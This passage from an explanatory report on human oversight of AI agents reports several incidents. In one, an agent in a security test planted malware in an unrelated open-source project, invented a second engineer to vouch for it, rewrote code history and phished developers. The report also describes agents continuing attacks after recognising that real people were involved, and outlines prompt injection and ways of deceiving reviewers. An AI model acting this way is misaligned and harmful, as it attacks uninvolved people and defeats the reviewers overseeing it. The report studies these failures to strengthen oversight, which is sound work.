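Even a perfect monitor would only have paged people. The first breach of Hugging Face came early on 11 July, so a page more than a day earlier could have arrived on about 10 July. The 27 June alarm had reached people thirteen days before that, and they let the test run. OpenAI's claim is about detection, so it doesn't address the failure to act on that alarm.

### Pause by default or continue by default

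A company has to decide whether an agent pauses or continues by default when nobody reaches a decision in time. Under continue by default, the agent keeps working until someone orders a stop. The choice matters when the responder is asleep, uncertain or afraid of making the wrong call, since both rules give the same result if the responder answers quickly and judges correctly.

Suppose Fennimore's guardian raises 40 serious alarms a month, of which one is real, and the responder sleeps through a quarter of them, answering those six hours later. If agents keep running by default until someone answers, a harmful agent runs all night about once every four months. Pausing by default prevents this, but about ten harmless pauses a month last until morning, and Fennimore loses about 59 hours of work. That comes to about 234 hours for each harmful night prevented. If a data leak costs $100,000, as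 in the earlier example, pausing is cheaper as long as an idle hour costs less than about $430.

This will usually favour pausing an agent that tunes invoices. It may not favour pausing one that runs a hospital's appointment system, where an hour of downtime is very disruptive, unless the system can fall back to a safe state.

The default also changes who has to justify their decision. If the agent continues by default, a responder who stops it has to defend that choice to the colleagues whose work they interrupted, while one who does nothing may never have to explain why. If the agent pauses by default, someone has to give a reason, under their own name, for letting it continue. But a pause also puts pressure on responders to declare the alarm false, because that is the quickest way to get an idle research team working again.

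OpenAI's procedure requires staff to pause the activity if they are uncertain, but it keeps running if nobody answers the alarm. Fennimore could prevent this by having ordinary software pause the agent if nobody answers before a timer runs out.

Monitoring and repair cost far more than an overnight pause, though OpenAI hasn't published how often its new procedure causes one. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. After the breach, it also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in August. Experts told Forlini that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

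### Pilots and passengers who carry on

Airline pilots are better trained for this kind of decision than any engineer on call at Fennimore. Airlines usually require a crew to break off the landing and try again (a go-around) if the aircraft is too fast, too high or badly lined up at a set height above the runway. Yet Blajev and Curtis, in their 2017 report for the Flight Safety Foundation, found that crews go around in only about 3% of these unstable approaches. They estimated that up to about 4% of approaches are unstable. At that rate, 10,000 approaches would include about 400 unstable ones, and crews would break off about 12 of them.

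Pilots know the rule and have the authority to follow it, but breaking off a landing requires a new decision, while continuing does not. Almost all landings that break the rule end safely, so each one makes the rule look less necessary. Blajev and Curtis found that many crews considered the criteria unrealistic and that managers did little when crews ignored them. OpenAI's staff may likewise have come to see stopping the system as less necessary if earlier breakouts had ended with a patch and no visible harm.

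Some of the pilots may have been right to continue, because a go-around has its own dangers, and a slightly fast approach to a long, dry runway may be safer to finish. A rule that experts break 97% of the time could be too strict, too weakly enforced, or both. Fennimore should treat ignored alarms as evidence about its thresholds as well as its staff.

In the escalator death at Boston's Davis station, described earlier, the bystanders had no training. According to Perez, two riders pulled briefly at the trapped man before moving on, and a transit employee finally stopped the escalator.

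Bystanders often help. A study of security-camera footage that Perez cites found that at least one person intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. The two riders at Davis tried to help but didn't press the stop button, perhaps because they didn't think of it. A responder woken at 2:10 could similarly spend ten minutes reading logs without thinking to pause the agent first. Fennimore can make this less likely by putting the pause command in the alarm message.

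People can also feel less pressure to act when others are present. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard someone apparently having a seizure over an intercom. Before the victim's voice cut off, 85% of those who believed they were the only listener reported it, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening. OpenAI pages three teams, which brings in more expertise but lets each team assume that another is dealing with the alarm. One named person should be responsible for pausing the activity, and everyone else should be able to pause it if that person doesn't.

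### Automation bias, lost vigilance and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking the evidence oneself. It leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the system doesn't flag. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated the second error in 1999 with students in a simulated cockpit. When an automated aid failed to flag certain events, the students using it responded correctly to only 59% of them, although their instruments still showed what was happening. Students without an aid responded correctly to 97% of the same events.

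Fennimore's responder could make the first error by trusting the guardian when it labels an alarm "probably harmless", and the second by assuming that a quiet night means nothing is wrong. A guardian could make the company less safe if engineers stop looking at the logs because they assume it will wake them. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders decided against a stop even though a machine had raised an alarm. They were not simply following the machine, so automation bias explains that failure less well than it explains others.

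Attention also fades when almost nothing happens. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer moving around a clock face and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour. Rarity itself also makes things easier to miss. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. Since most guardian alarms are false, a responder's conditions are much closer to the one-in-a-hundred case.

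People who get too many requests develop approval fatigue, the habit of agreeing to requests without reading them properly. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code approved 93% of the permission requests they saw. That figure alone doesn't prove they were careless, because most of the requests were probably harmless. To measure fatigue, a company would have to compare how often people approve harmful requests when they have seen five requests and when they have seen five hundred.

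In Anthropic's figures from February 2026, new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. This may be a sensible way to supervise an agent that makes ordinary mistakes, but it works poorly for an action that takes three seconds and can't be undone.

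The remedy is to ask people less often. If Fennimore's engineer has to approve 200 file edits a day, the request to copy customer records will look like another edit. It will stand out if the program allows routine edits without asking. This depends on someone deciding correctly which actions are routine, and an agent or an outsider may try to disguise a dangerous action as a routine one.

### Blame without control

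Laws and company policies often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. Some forbid decisions made by software alone, some require that an official be able to overrule the software, and others require the official's involvement to be meaningful. Green compared these requirements with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. They often miss the software's errors and may overrule it when it is right.

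Green also concludes that a policy requiring human oversight can make a faulty system seem acceptable, because officials and suppliers can point to the person who was supposed to catch its mistakes. Green therefore wants agencies to show, before adopting a system, that it is suitable for the task and that the proposed oversight works in practice. The public should then be able to review the agencies' justification.

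His study is about government decisions on matters such as bail and benefits, in which an official has to judge each case better than the software does. Pausing an agent is easier, since the responder needs only enough doubt to justify a delay. The objection is much stronger when the same responder has to decide within 30 minutes that an alarm is conclusively false.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was crossing the road. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors had decided years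 earlier not to charge Uber. US accident investigators also criticised the company, which had reduced the crew from two people to one and had no adequate way to deal with the inattention that such work produces.

The driver had a brake pedal and a duty to watch the road, so she bears some of the blame. But the company had designed a job that people predictably do badly. OpenAI's on-call staff raise the same question of how to divide blame between individuals and their company. Their advice on 27 June is the easiest mistake to identify in the timeline, but they had not decided to run the tests without the company's best monitors, and others may have decided to restart the tests on 7 July. Nobody can divide the responsibility fairly until OpenAI explains who could have ordered a stop and what those people knew.

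At Fennimore, the manager could hold the on-call engineer responsible for every missed stop while complaining whenever a pause delays the invoices. The engineer would then be blamed for a trade-off the manager had chosen. A manager who wants fewer pauses should raise the threshold and sign the decision.

### Do training, time and clear rules help?

Defenders of human oversight reply that these failures come from poor preparation and badly designed jobs. Good evidence supports part of this. In later experiments, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and these participants made fewer automation bias errors. Holding participants responsible for other things, such as responding quickly, did not have the same effect. Fennimore should therefore judge its responders by whether their decisions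 were sound and avoid rewarding them for clearing alarms quickly.

After the same researchers taught people about automation bias, those people were less likely to follow wrong advice but just as likely to miss events that the system had not announced. Working in pairs reduced neither error. A second engineer watching the same screen, with no alarm showing, may add little. Fennimore would do better to give that engineer a different source of information, such as the database's own logs.

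Practice with realistic cases looks more promising. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that volunteers missed fewer rare targets when their search was interrupted by short bursts of common targets with immediate feedback. A company could imitate this by planting harmless test alarms and telling responders afterwards how they did. It would have to avoid teaching staff that a surprising alarm is probably a test.

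More time can improve judgement too. When Rastogi and colleagues (2022) asked people to make predictions with help from an AI system, those with more time were less likely to stay close to its wrong suggestions. The tasks took seconds, so the result is weak evidence about whether 30 minutes is enough to understand the work of 1,200 agents. A pause is useful partly because it gives responders more time to think without leaving the agent running.

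The evidence for clear rules is less encouraging, since the go-around rule is clear and crews still ignore it in 97% of cases. Managers probably need to enforce a rule and to support people when a justified stop turns out to have been unnecessary. OpenAI's responders acted on 5 July, when the store had already failed and the break-in was obvious. Fennimore's responder has to act at 2:10, before any records have moved. Pausing the agent will be the right decision even if the engineer explains in the morning that the copying was allowed.

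## How can a human reviewer be deceived?

OpenAI's responders had accurate information on 27 June and let the agents continue anyway. Fennimore's reviewer, by contrast, might be rested, careful and willing to refuse the agent's code change on Wednesday morning, but if the description of the change is false, they will be judging something other than the actual change.

### Who is behind the deception

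An outsider can deceive the reviewer through the agent. Agents read emails, web pages and documents from strangers, who can hide instructions in them that the agent then follows. This is called prompt injection. The agent carries on under Fennimore's account and may pass the outsider's lie to the reviewer along with its ordinary work. The reviewer assumes the agent is still working for the company that deployed it, though a record of what the agent had read might show otherwise.

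An agent can also mislead a reviewer without an outsider's involvement. It might describe its code misleadingly because it can finish its task only if the code is approved, or because it is pursuing a goal that its developers never intended. In either case, the reviewer's mistake is to treat the agent's report as neutral. The reviewer could instead compare the report with the code change itself.

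Sometimes a colleague deceives the reviewer, although oversight often assumes that everyone inside the organisation wants the review to work. An engineer who wants a change released before the end of the month could tell the reviewer that the security team has already cleared it. The reviewer could expose the lie by calling the security team, but not by checking the engineer's identity, which is genuine.

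An outsider can also become an insider before attacking. In 2024 an engineer discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a compression program that many Linux systems include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had planted it after about two years of apparently useful work. Other accounts had pressed the original maintainer to share control of the project, and Jia Tan had become a maintainer before the attack.

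A reviewer looking at a false description often can't tell whether an outsider, the agent or a colleague caused it. The company needs to know which in order to fix the problem, because removing a poisoned document won't help if the agent misleads people without it, and replacing the agent won't stop a dishonest engineer.

### What the reviewer gets wrong

| What is false | How it might look at Fennimore | The assumption that fails |
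|---|---|---|
| The description of the action | The agent describes a change that speeds up invoices, but the change also copies customer records | The reviewer is approving what the program will actually do |
| The evidence | The tests all pass, according to a file that the agent can edit | The records are independent of the agent |
| The people vouching for it | Two engineers endorse the change, but the agent runs both accounts | Two names mean two people who each looked |
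| The urgency | The invoices will supposedly fail at noon unless someone approves the change | Waiting to check would do more harm than approving |

Reviewers rely on descriptions because three sentences are much quicker to read than 2,000 lines of code. Even the final approval dialog can mislead them, since security researchers have made such dialogs misdescribe the action the user was approving. A persuasive description can also mislead automated reviewers, as Melo and colleagues found.

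False evidence is harder to spot than a false description, because a careful reviewer checks the evidence to avoid relying on the description. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that investigators ordinarily treat logs and version histories as traces of the conduct under review, but an agent may create and alter those traces itself. Fennimore's reviewer could at least find out whether the agent had permission to edit the test results file.

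False endorsements can mislead a reviewer more than one might expect. Suppose, with invented figures, that one change in ten is harmful, and that an honest engineer endorses 95% of harmless changes and 20% of harmful ones. If two engineers independently endorse a change, the chance that it is harmful falls from 10% to about 0.5%. But if the agent runs both engineers' accounts and endorses everything, the chance is still 10%, and a reviewer who believes the endorsements are independent underestimates the risk by a factor of about 20. An impostor can also order a stop, as the case of Ash showed.

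A false claim of urgency can deceive a reviewer even when everything else they hear is true, because it takes away the time to check. The reviewer could ask who a delay would hurt and call that person. A reviewer with approval fatigue may let a change through even without a deadline.

### The agent that invented a second engineer

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that an agent had tried several of these deceptions on real people. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs in which agents built on seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

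Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). These percentages are only a rough guide, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity. Some later agents also reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left on GitHub, a site where developers share code.

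In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 mistook myNetwork, an unrelated open-source program, for part of its challenge. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, the agent had noticed that the developer's email domain also appeared in the test network's records. It hid malware in a change it proposed to myNetwork.

The first person to object was Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas. He was using GitHub to build a portfolio after more than 20 internship rejections, Reuters (2026) reports. When Demir posted a warning, the agent replied that the change was harmless. The agent also controlled a second account, supposedly belonging to an engineer in Germany called Lena Brandt, and used it to agree with its own reply.

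The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* adds that the agent rewrote the code's history to remove evidence, timed its endorsements to look independent, and emailed developers under invented names. The description, the code's history and the supporters were therefore all false, and the agent kept pressing the maintainer to accept the change.

Demir thought he was dealing with a person. He told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He then ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to examine it, and both checks supported his warning. The isolation mattered because, according to AISI's technical report (excerpted in Willison, 2026), the agent briefly had access to the environment in which a suspicious user was testing the code.

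The creator of myNetwork rejected the change "for security reasons". The decisive evidence was in the code, because comments about it couldn't change what it did. Two accounts supported the change and one opposed it, so counting opinions would have favoured approval. The age of the accounts was another possible clue, since the agent had created its identities during the test.

### How much did the test settings matter?

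AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had not told them to avoid social engineering. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear to have no permitted solution, but other agents overstepped with correct instructions too. AISI did not monitor the runs live. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July, when a security tool flagged traffic leaving through the anonymity network Tor. Staff ended every run within about an hour of the discovery.

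Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with these settings attacked real targets. The settings do make the hacking much less surprising, but they explain the invented engineer less well, because removing a filter against hacking is not an instruction to argue with a student under two names. According to The Record, AISI wrote in its technical report that the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents earlier that summer had not involved deception directed at people.

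AISI says that the public can't buy the models in the configurations it tested, and that it has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. But agents in ordinary use have put pressure on reviewers. Anthropic (2026) recounts that an agent running on a program called OpenClaw published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, to make him reverse his decision to reject its code. Such pressure can work without any false claims if reviewers start approving changes to avoid being attacked.

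### Did the agent know that the people were real?

AISI could not establish in August whether the agent recognised that it was deceiving real people. In a November follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how the model responded to evidence that the people were real. They restarted it from a summary of its earlier work, just before it submitted the malicious code, and simulated everything it did afterwards. They then added facts to the summary suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the challenge.

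After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually gave the right answer when the researchers asked whether the attack would harm a real person. But when they let it continue the task instead, it went on with the attack, including in all 25 trials with 16 additions. In 25 further trials, the summary also included an explicit instruction not to attack, and the model still attacked in 3 of them. Five of the six other models compared often showed a similar gap between answer and action, though for some the gap depended on how the researchers worded the question.

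The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. In 90% of its answers it cited an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers keep one. In 12% it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although the model came out in June 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues found no clearly invalid reasons for thinking the maintainer was real. They call this pattern motivated reasoning, meaning the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task acceptably. They suspect training rewarded this habit, but they had no access to the training data that could confirm it.

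A reviewer who searches the agent's reasoning for a plan to lie may therefore find only a mistake. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor probably would not have flagged the model's actions, because its reasoning made them look justified. Asking the agent directly is still worthwhile if the reviewer gives more weight to answers that favor stopping it. "This would harm a real person" is a good reason to stop the agent, but someone needs to check the claim that "the maintainer is simulated."

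Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated challenges to test whether the behaviour was limited to one incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 0% to 8%. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning usually described the results it received as fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet. Newer Anthropic models had very low rates, but they often suspected that their behaviour was being tested, which could explain some of the improvement. The simulations had no human reviewers, so they can't show how often the deception would have succeeded.

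### What one refusal shows

The refusal at myNetwork shows that people can withstand a sustained deception by a capable agent if somebody examines the code. But it is the only case on record, so it is poor evidence of how often they would. Even if maintainers accepted such changes 19 times out of 20, a single case would still have a 5% chance of ending in a refusal.

An agent can also ask many reviewers to approve the same change. If each reviewer independently refused a malicious change 95% of the time, an agent that asked 20 of them would have a 64% chance of getting at least one approval.

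Nobody knows what the maintainer would have done without Demir's warning, and Demir was there by luck. Fennimore's code is private, so no student will happen to read it. AISI says that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance. The known cases are also a biased sample, because a deception that fails in public is easier to find than one that succeeds. AISI has begun searching about 40,000 earlier test records for similar behaviour, according to The Record.

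### Do people notice when their own agent misleads them?

Demir was suspicious of a stranger's code, but people may be less alert when they have given an agent the task themselves. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 303 such people in *Are You Sure?*. Each participant used an agent for three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, preparing a medical report or handling email. The researchers had corrupted something that the agent read, remembered or used as a tool.

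The hiring agent, for example, favoured the wrong candidate, and the medical agent exaggerated a patient's depression score. A coding agent recommended a malicious software package, and the email agent leaked private information and deleted the evidence. Participants believed they were there to do the tasks. Afterwards the researchers asked them whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

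The researchers also assigned each participant one of three kinds of warning. The table gives the share who noticed something.

| Warning | Everyone | Technical professionals | Other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| A reminder beside every response | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| A dialog that interrupted the work when the output was suspicious | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

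People also noticed something odd much more often than they identified it. With only the opening notice, 2.7% correctly described what had gone wrong. Li and colleagues present the 8.6% as a share of participants, but it is probably a share of tasks, because 85 of the 303 people (28%) noticed a problem at some point. The share of tasks is more useful to a company, because a single unnoticed leak can cause serious harm.

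The professionals did slightly worse than other users under every warning. Li and colleagues call this the expert's paradox, and suggest it may happen because experts check the quality of an agent's work but trust the process behind it. This explanation is plausible, and none of the professionals noticed the malicious package in the coding task, compared with 8.1% of other users. But the paper reports no significance test for the overall gap, and a difference of 2.8 percentage points between groups of 69 and 114 people could easily be chance. The safer conclusion is that technical expertise gave no visible protection.

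Participants who had rated themselves good at spotting problems with AI did not notice more of the manipulations either. They noticed 8.0%, compared with 8.9% for less confident participants. Participants who reported trusting the agent less during the task noticed 23%, compared with 7% for those who trusted it more. Li and colleagues treat low trust as a predictor of noticing, but participants rated their trust after finishing the task, so noticing a problem may have lowered their trust instead.

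These people were paid volunteers, not reviewers. They had invented tasks and little to lose, and they wanted to get the work done. Fennimore's reviewer, whose job is to look for faults, would probably do better. The engineer who set the agent its task is in a position much more like the volunteers', and might accept the agent's explanation for the slow invoices without looking further.

### What the warnings achieved

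The interrupting dialog appeared only when the agent's output was suspicious, and participants had to acknowledge it before continuing. In three out of four cases, they still reported nothing unusual afterwards. A real warning system would do worse, because it would first have to detect the manipulation.

The dialog helped most where checking was easy. For web searches, the share of participants who noticed rose from 9.8% with the opening notice to 50% with the dialog, and for cover letters from 6.3% to 40%. It rose only from 7.9% to 15% for travel bookings and from 9.3% to 15% for email. To catch the false taxi fare in the travel task, participants had to look up the price elsewhere. Fennimore's reviewer may likewise click past a warning about a code change if the only way to check the change takes two hours.

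Participants who missed the manipulation often trusted agents more after seeing the stronger warnings, and several explained that the alerts made the system seem well protected. Fennimore's reviewer might likewise assume that a change that has passed so many safety screens must be fine.

Two problems call for caution about the size of these effects. The paper describes three groups of about 100 people in its method but reports groups of 183, 60 and 60 in its results, without explaining the difference. The experiment also had no uncorrupted agents, so it can't show how often the warnings made people suspicious of honest work. The warnings did more than raise general suspicion, though, because the share of people who correctly identified the manipulation rose from 2.7% with the opening notice to 17.2% with the dialog.

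### Can an agent talk a reviewer round?

Most of these participants never argued with their agent. Demir did, and although he was right about the code, detailed replies from two accounts gave him doubts. His case raises the question of how well a trained reviewer would resist a skilled persuader.

An agent is more likely to mislead a reviewer about things that are hard to check, such as whether a delay would do harm or whether an absent colleague agreed. However well the agent argues, the reviewer can still look for malware in the code. Reviewers can also limit the effect of the agent's arguments by testing the code before reading them.

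Covert persuasion appears much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla studied 3,160 people. A chatbot quietly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 21 points.

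Gradual influence might matter more if it changed how carefully the reviewer checks. After an agent submits 200 sound code changes, the reviewer has good reason to spend less time on the next one, even though the agent has made no argument. One teacher in the study by Li and colleagues had believed AI needed double or triple checking, but decided after using the corrupted agents that "this was just fine".

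## What makes the oversight chain harder to deceive?

Fennimore can defend against deception by changing what its reviewer sees, who confirms a claim, and what happens when nobody can confirm it. It can't rely on the reviewer becoming suspicious at the right moment, as Demir did. Payment departments, hospitals and airports have used similar defences for years, but some of the most popular have done poorly when researchers measured them.

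### Show the real action

A false description does less damage if the reviewer doesn't depend on it. When Fennimore's agent proposes "faster invoices", the reviewer's screen should show what the program is about to do, based on a record the agent has no permission to edit. A server the agent can't access should also run the tests, so the agent can't invent the results.

Many approval prompts show too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A one-line command that runs a script looks routine, but approving it approves everything in the script. Fennimore's prompt should read "copies 40,000 customer records to the test server". *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests also showing whether the user could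 recover from the action.

The reviewer needs to see the agent's actions as well as its finished code, because the copying would leave no trace in the code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The developers were volunteers describing their own habits, so the exact figure may not apply elsewhere, but it suggests that people who review code carefully can fail to give actions the same attention.

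The log of one night's work can run to thousands of lines, and if the agent summarizes it, the reviewer is again relying on the agent's description. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes checking such summaries against the raw logs. Even with a perfect log, the reviewer can't tell whether the engineer permitted the copying.

### Call back on a number you already have

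To find out, the reviewer has to ask the engineer and be sure the engineer is the one answering. Companies face the same problem when a supplier emails to say its bank details have changed. The usual defence is a call-back, in which an employee phones the supplier on a number from the company's own records. The call stops an impostor who controls the email account but not the phone.

AFP (2026), the Association for Financial Professionals, asked 465 corporate finance professionals in the United States about their defences against email fraud.

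| Defence | Organisations using it | Rated "very effective" |
|---|---|---|
| Call-back on a number from official records | 94% | 63% |
| Policy for verifying changes to invoices and bank details | 96% | 58% |
| Senior sign-off for large payments | 94% | 52% |
| Passcode known only to the two parties | 42% | 52% |
| Training staff to recognise fraudulent emails | 96% | 42% |

The survey ratings are opinions, not measured reductions in fraud. A finance department knows which frauds its call-backs caught, but may not know how many of them would have failed anyway. Still, respondents rated call-backs highest of the eight defences, well above general staff training, although nearly every organisation uses both.

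Call-backs often fail because staff take a shortcut. One respondent's accounts team phoned to confirm new bank details but used the number in the fraudster's email. The company kept its money only because its system failed to save the new details, and a later transfer bounced. AFP's *The 2026 Payments Fraud Outlook* (2026) describes teams that skipped the call or asked for confirmation in the same email thread as the request. In another case, a fraudster's call appeared to come from a bank's real phone number, and the company discovered the fraud by contacting the bank independently.

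At Fennimore, the number should come from a staff directory that the agent can't edit. The company's help desk should use the same directory before resetting anyone's password, since an impostor with a new password could approve requests as that employee. In Mitchell (2026), *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*, Zain Javed of the security firm Citation Cyber says that unsolicited support arriving with a request is a reason to slow down. The invented engineer who vouched for the malicious code at myNetwork provided this kind of support.

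A call-back takes a few minutes if the engineer answers and hours if they are asleep. It confirms who is speaking, but not whether they are telling the truth.

### Refuse when the evidence is missing

If nobody answers the reviewer's phone call, the reviewer should refuse the request for now. This rule guards against false urgency and claims that nobody can check, such as a claim that a colleague now on holiday approved the request earlier. Unlike pause by default, it applies when a reviewer has responded but doesn't have enough evidence to approve the request.

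AFP credits one company's "stop, think and ask" policy, which required further checks, with helping to stop a fraudster who impersonated a chief financial officer on a video call and demanded an urgent payment. This is one success story from a survey, and nobody knows how many companies with similar policies paid anyway.

Suppose 20 of the requests that reach Fennimore's reviewer each month lack evidence, and refusing each one causes a delay that costs $200. The rule then costs $4,000 a month. At $100,000 per data leak, as in the earlier example, the rule breaks even if it prevents one leak every 25 months.

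A refusal works less well if the agent can try another way to get the same result. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for alternative paths after a refusal. An agent that has been refused permission to copy customer records might ask to back up the database instead, and a different reviewer might approve it. Fennimore should therefore refuse to let customer records leave the live database by any route, and enforce the refusal through the agent's credentials. The next reviewer should also see the earlier refusal.

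### Why a second approver helps less than expected

A second approver is meant to catch a deception that gets past the first. Suppose a deception fools each approver 20% of the time. If they judge independently, it fools both 20% × 20% = 4% of the time.

Now suppose half of all deceptions rest on evidence that both approvers use, such as the same falsified test report, and so fool both or neither. In that half, both approvers are wrong 20% of the time. In the other half, they are both wrong 4% of the time. The overall rate is

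0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 4% = 12%

Out of 1,000 attempts, one approver would let 200 through and two independent approvers would let 40 through. Fennimore's two approvers let 120 through because they rely on the same evidence. A third approver who relies on that evidence would reduce this only to 104. However many such approvers Fennimore adds, at least 100 attempts will succeed, because in those cases the evidence they all share is misleading.

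Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula for two checkers. When both have the same error rate p, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here ρ is the correlation between the checkers' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the checkers always fail together. Fennimore's approvers have p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, which again gives a joint failure rate of 12%. The company can therefore reduce joint failures by making the approvers more independent or by making each one harder to fool.

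| Deceptions resting on shared evidence | Both fooled, if each is fooled 20% of the time | Both fooled, if each is fooled 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 1% |
| One in ten | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| Half | 12% | 5.5% |
| All | 20% | 10% |

AI checkers have the same weakness. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models.

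Choosing a guardian from another model family may therefore help less than hoped. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is another reason to choose a guardian because it is hard to fool rather than because it comes from a different developer.

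Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, a tester can ask both models whether 61 is smaller than 72, and separately whether it is larger. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share at least one error. After a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, this check exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in their written answers, depending on the data. It can't expose the rest, in which both models consistently gave the same wrong answer.

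### What hospitals learned from double-checking

Hospitals often ask two nurses to check a high-risk drug before a patient receives it. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two checkers and 2.98 with one. That is a reduction of about 29%, far smaller than one would expect if the two checks were independent and each caught most errors. The researchers who made the comparison questioned whether the difference mattered clinically.

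*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking lowers error rates. Most of the reviewed studies had not defined independent double-checking or measured whether nurses did it. The review therefore provides little evidence about how well a truly independent check would work, but it shows that a hospital can't assume two signatures mean two independent checks.

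According to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, double-checks in practice range from independent verification to "primed" checks, in which the second nurse mainly confirms what the first has said. Interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse make these checks harder to carry out. Double-checking also spreads responsibility between the two nurses.

Companies can make the same mistake with payments. An AFP respondent describes a scammer who took over a supplier's mailbox and sent false invoices, which passed "all approval steps". Another approver looking at the same invoice would probably not have helped.

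### What makes two approvers independent?

The approvers should use different evidence. At Fennimore, the first approver could read the code change while the second reads the database's own log and phones the engineer. Someone who falsified the test report would then fool only the first. Each should also record a decision before seeing the other's, or the second may simply agree with the first.

It also helps if the approvers use different tools. If both ask the same model to explain the change, one misleading answer can fool them both. The second approver could instead use ordinary software that counts how many records the change would touch. This may be less convenient than a chatbot, but a persuasive comment in the code won't affect the count.

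The people who approve an agent's actions should report to different managers. Two engineers who both answer to the head of engineering may both approve a doubtful change because that manager wants the invoices out. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who benefits from the agent's work should be responsible for approving it. A small company may need to ask someone in finance, who would know less about the code but could still refuse to release customer data.

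Requiring a second approver also delays more legitimate work, as with restarts, so the company should require one only for actions that could do serious damage.

### Time, and permission to say no

A reviewer who has the right evidence may still approve a bad request to avoid annoying a colleague. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that reviewers should be able to override a system without harming their careers. It also recommends that they give a reason whether they agree or disagree, and that someone check a sample of their approvals for rubber-stamping.

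The book also recommends that reviewers form their own judgement before they see the system's recommendation. It cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI's wrong answer.

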